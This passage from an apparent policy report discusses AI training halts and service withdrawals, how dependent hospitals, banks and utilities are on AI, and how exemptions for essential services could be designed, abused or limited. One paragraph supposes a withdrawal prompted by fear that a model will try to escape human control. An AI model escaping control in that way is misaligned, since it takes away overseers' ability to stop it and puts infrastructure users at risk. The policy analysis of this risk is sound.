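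A training halt would affect defence more slowly. If it applied only to American companies, open-weight developers elsewhere might catch up in about half a year, and defenders would lose their lead. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A worldwide halt would leave the gap largely unchanged.

Operators could measure part of this dependence fairly cheaply. For one month, a hospital could split its patches among three teams, one with a frontier model, one with an open-weight model and one with neither, and record how many days each took to test and install them. Software companies could run the same comparison on how long they take to write a fix. If the open-weight team was nearly as fast as the frontier team, withdrawal of the frontier model would be much less worrying.

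### Exempting essential services

In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton and colleagues warn that it may soon become "prohibitively costly" to reverse the use of AI in critical infrastructure. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

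The paper also points out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a utility came to need a hosted model to restore power after a blackout, the same blackout might also cut off the data centre that runs the model.

This warning does not yet fit most integrations in the table, which would either keep running or have people who could take over. It is plausible as a forecast, though, and some companies have already cut staff too far after adopting AI. Pendleton and colleagues want to make AI in infrastructure more resilient, not to halt it, but many of the same measures would help with both, since a utility that can survive a technical failure of its AI is better prepared for the AI's withdrawal.

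One reply to the warning is that a halt can exempt essential services. A training halt in effect does this already. In a service withdrawal, a government could let approved hospitals, banks and utilities stay connected while developers cut off other customers. This exemption would have to be ready beforehand, whereas the one for Mythos 5 in June took two weeks.

Whether an exemption makes sense depends on why the government wants the withdrawal. Exemptions work well when the concern is misuse, such as criminals designing weapons with the model, because a hospital that uses it to draft discharge letters adds little risk. They work poorly when the fear is that the model itself will try to escape human control, since a power grid is one of the worst places to leave it running. In that kind of emergency, an operator would need a fallback that doesn't involve the withdrawn model at all.

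Exemptions also create ways to evade a halt. A bank could use a model approved for payments to write marketing emails, and a software vendor could claim that all its customers are essential. Criminals could steal a hospital's access, and a country could train a new model in a data centre it had declared essential for hospitals.

Limits on volume would make some of this easier to catch. A hospital that writes notes for 1,000 visits a day, at 10,000 tokens per note, needs about 10 million tokens a day. If its account suddenly used 500 million, the developer could suspend it and ask why. Limits work well for notes and payments, where demand is predictable, but less well for software defence, where a team may need far more computing power in the week after someone finds a serious flaw. An attacker's requests can also look very similar to a defender's.

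Another problem is that an exemption can increase dependence. If a hospital expects to keep its AI in any halt, it has less reason to pay for staff who can work without AI. After a few years it may be unable to give up the exemption, and reversing its dependence will be as costly as Pendleton and colleagues predict.

Governments could reduce this problem by making exemptions temporary. An exemption might last 90 days, with an extension only for operators that had rehearsed working without the model and could show what they still lacked. The hospital in the earlier example, which needed 12 hours to bring in enough pharmacists, could use those 90 days to set up an on-call rota.
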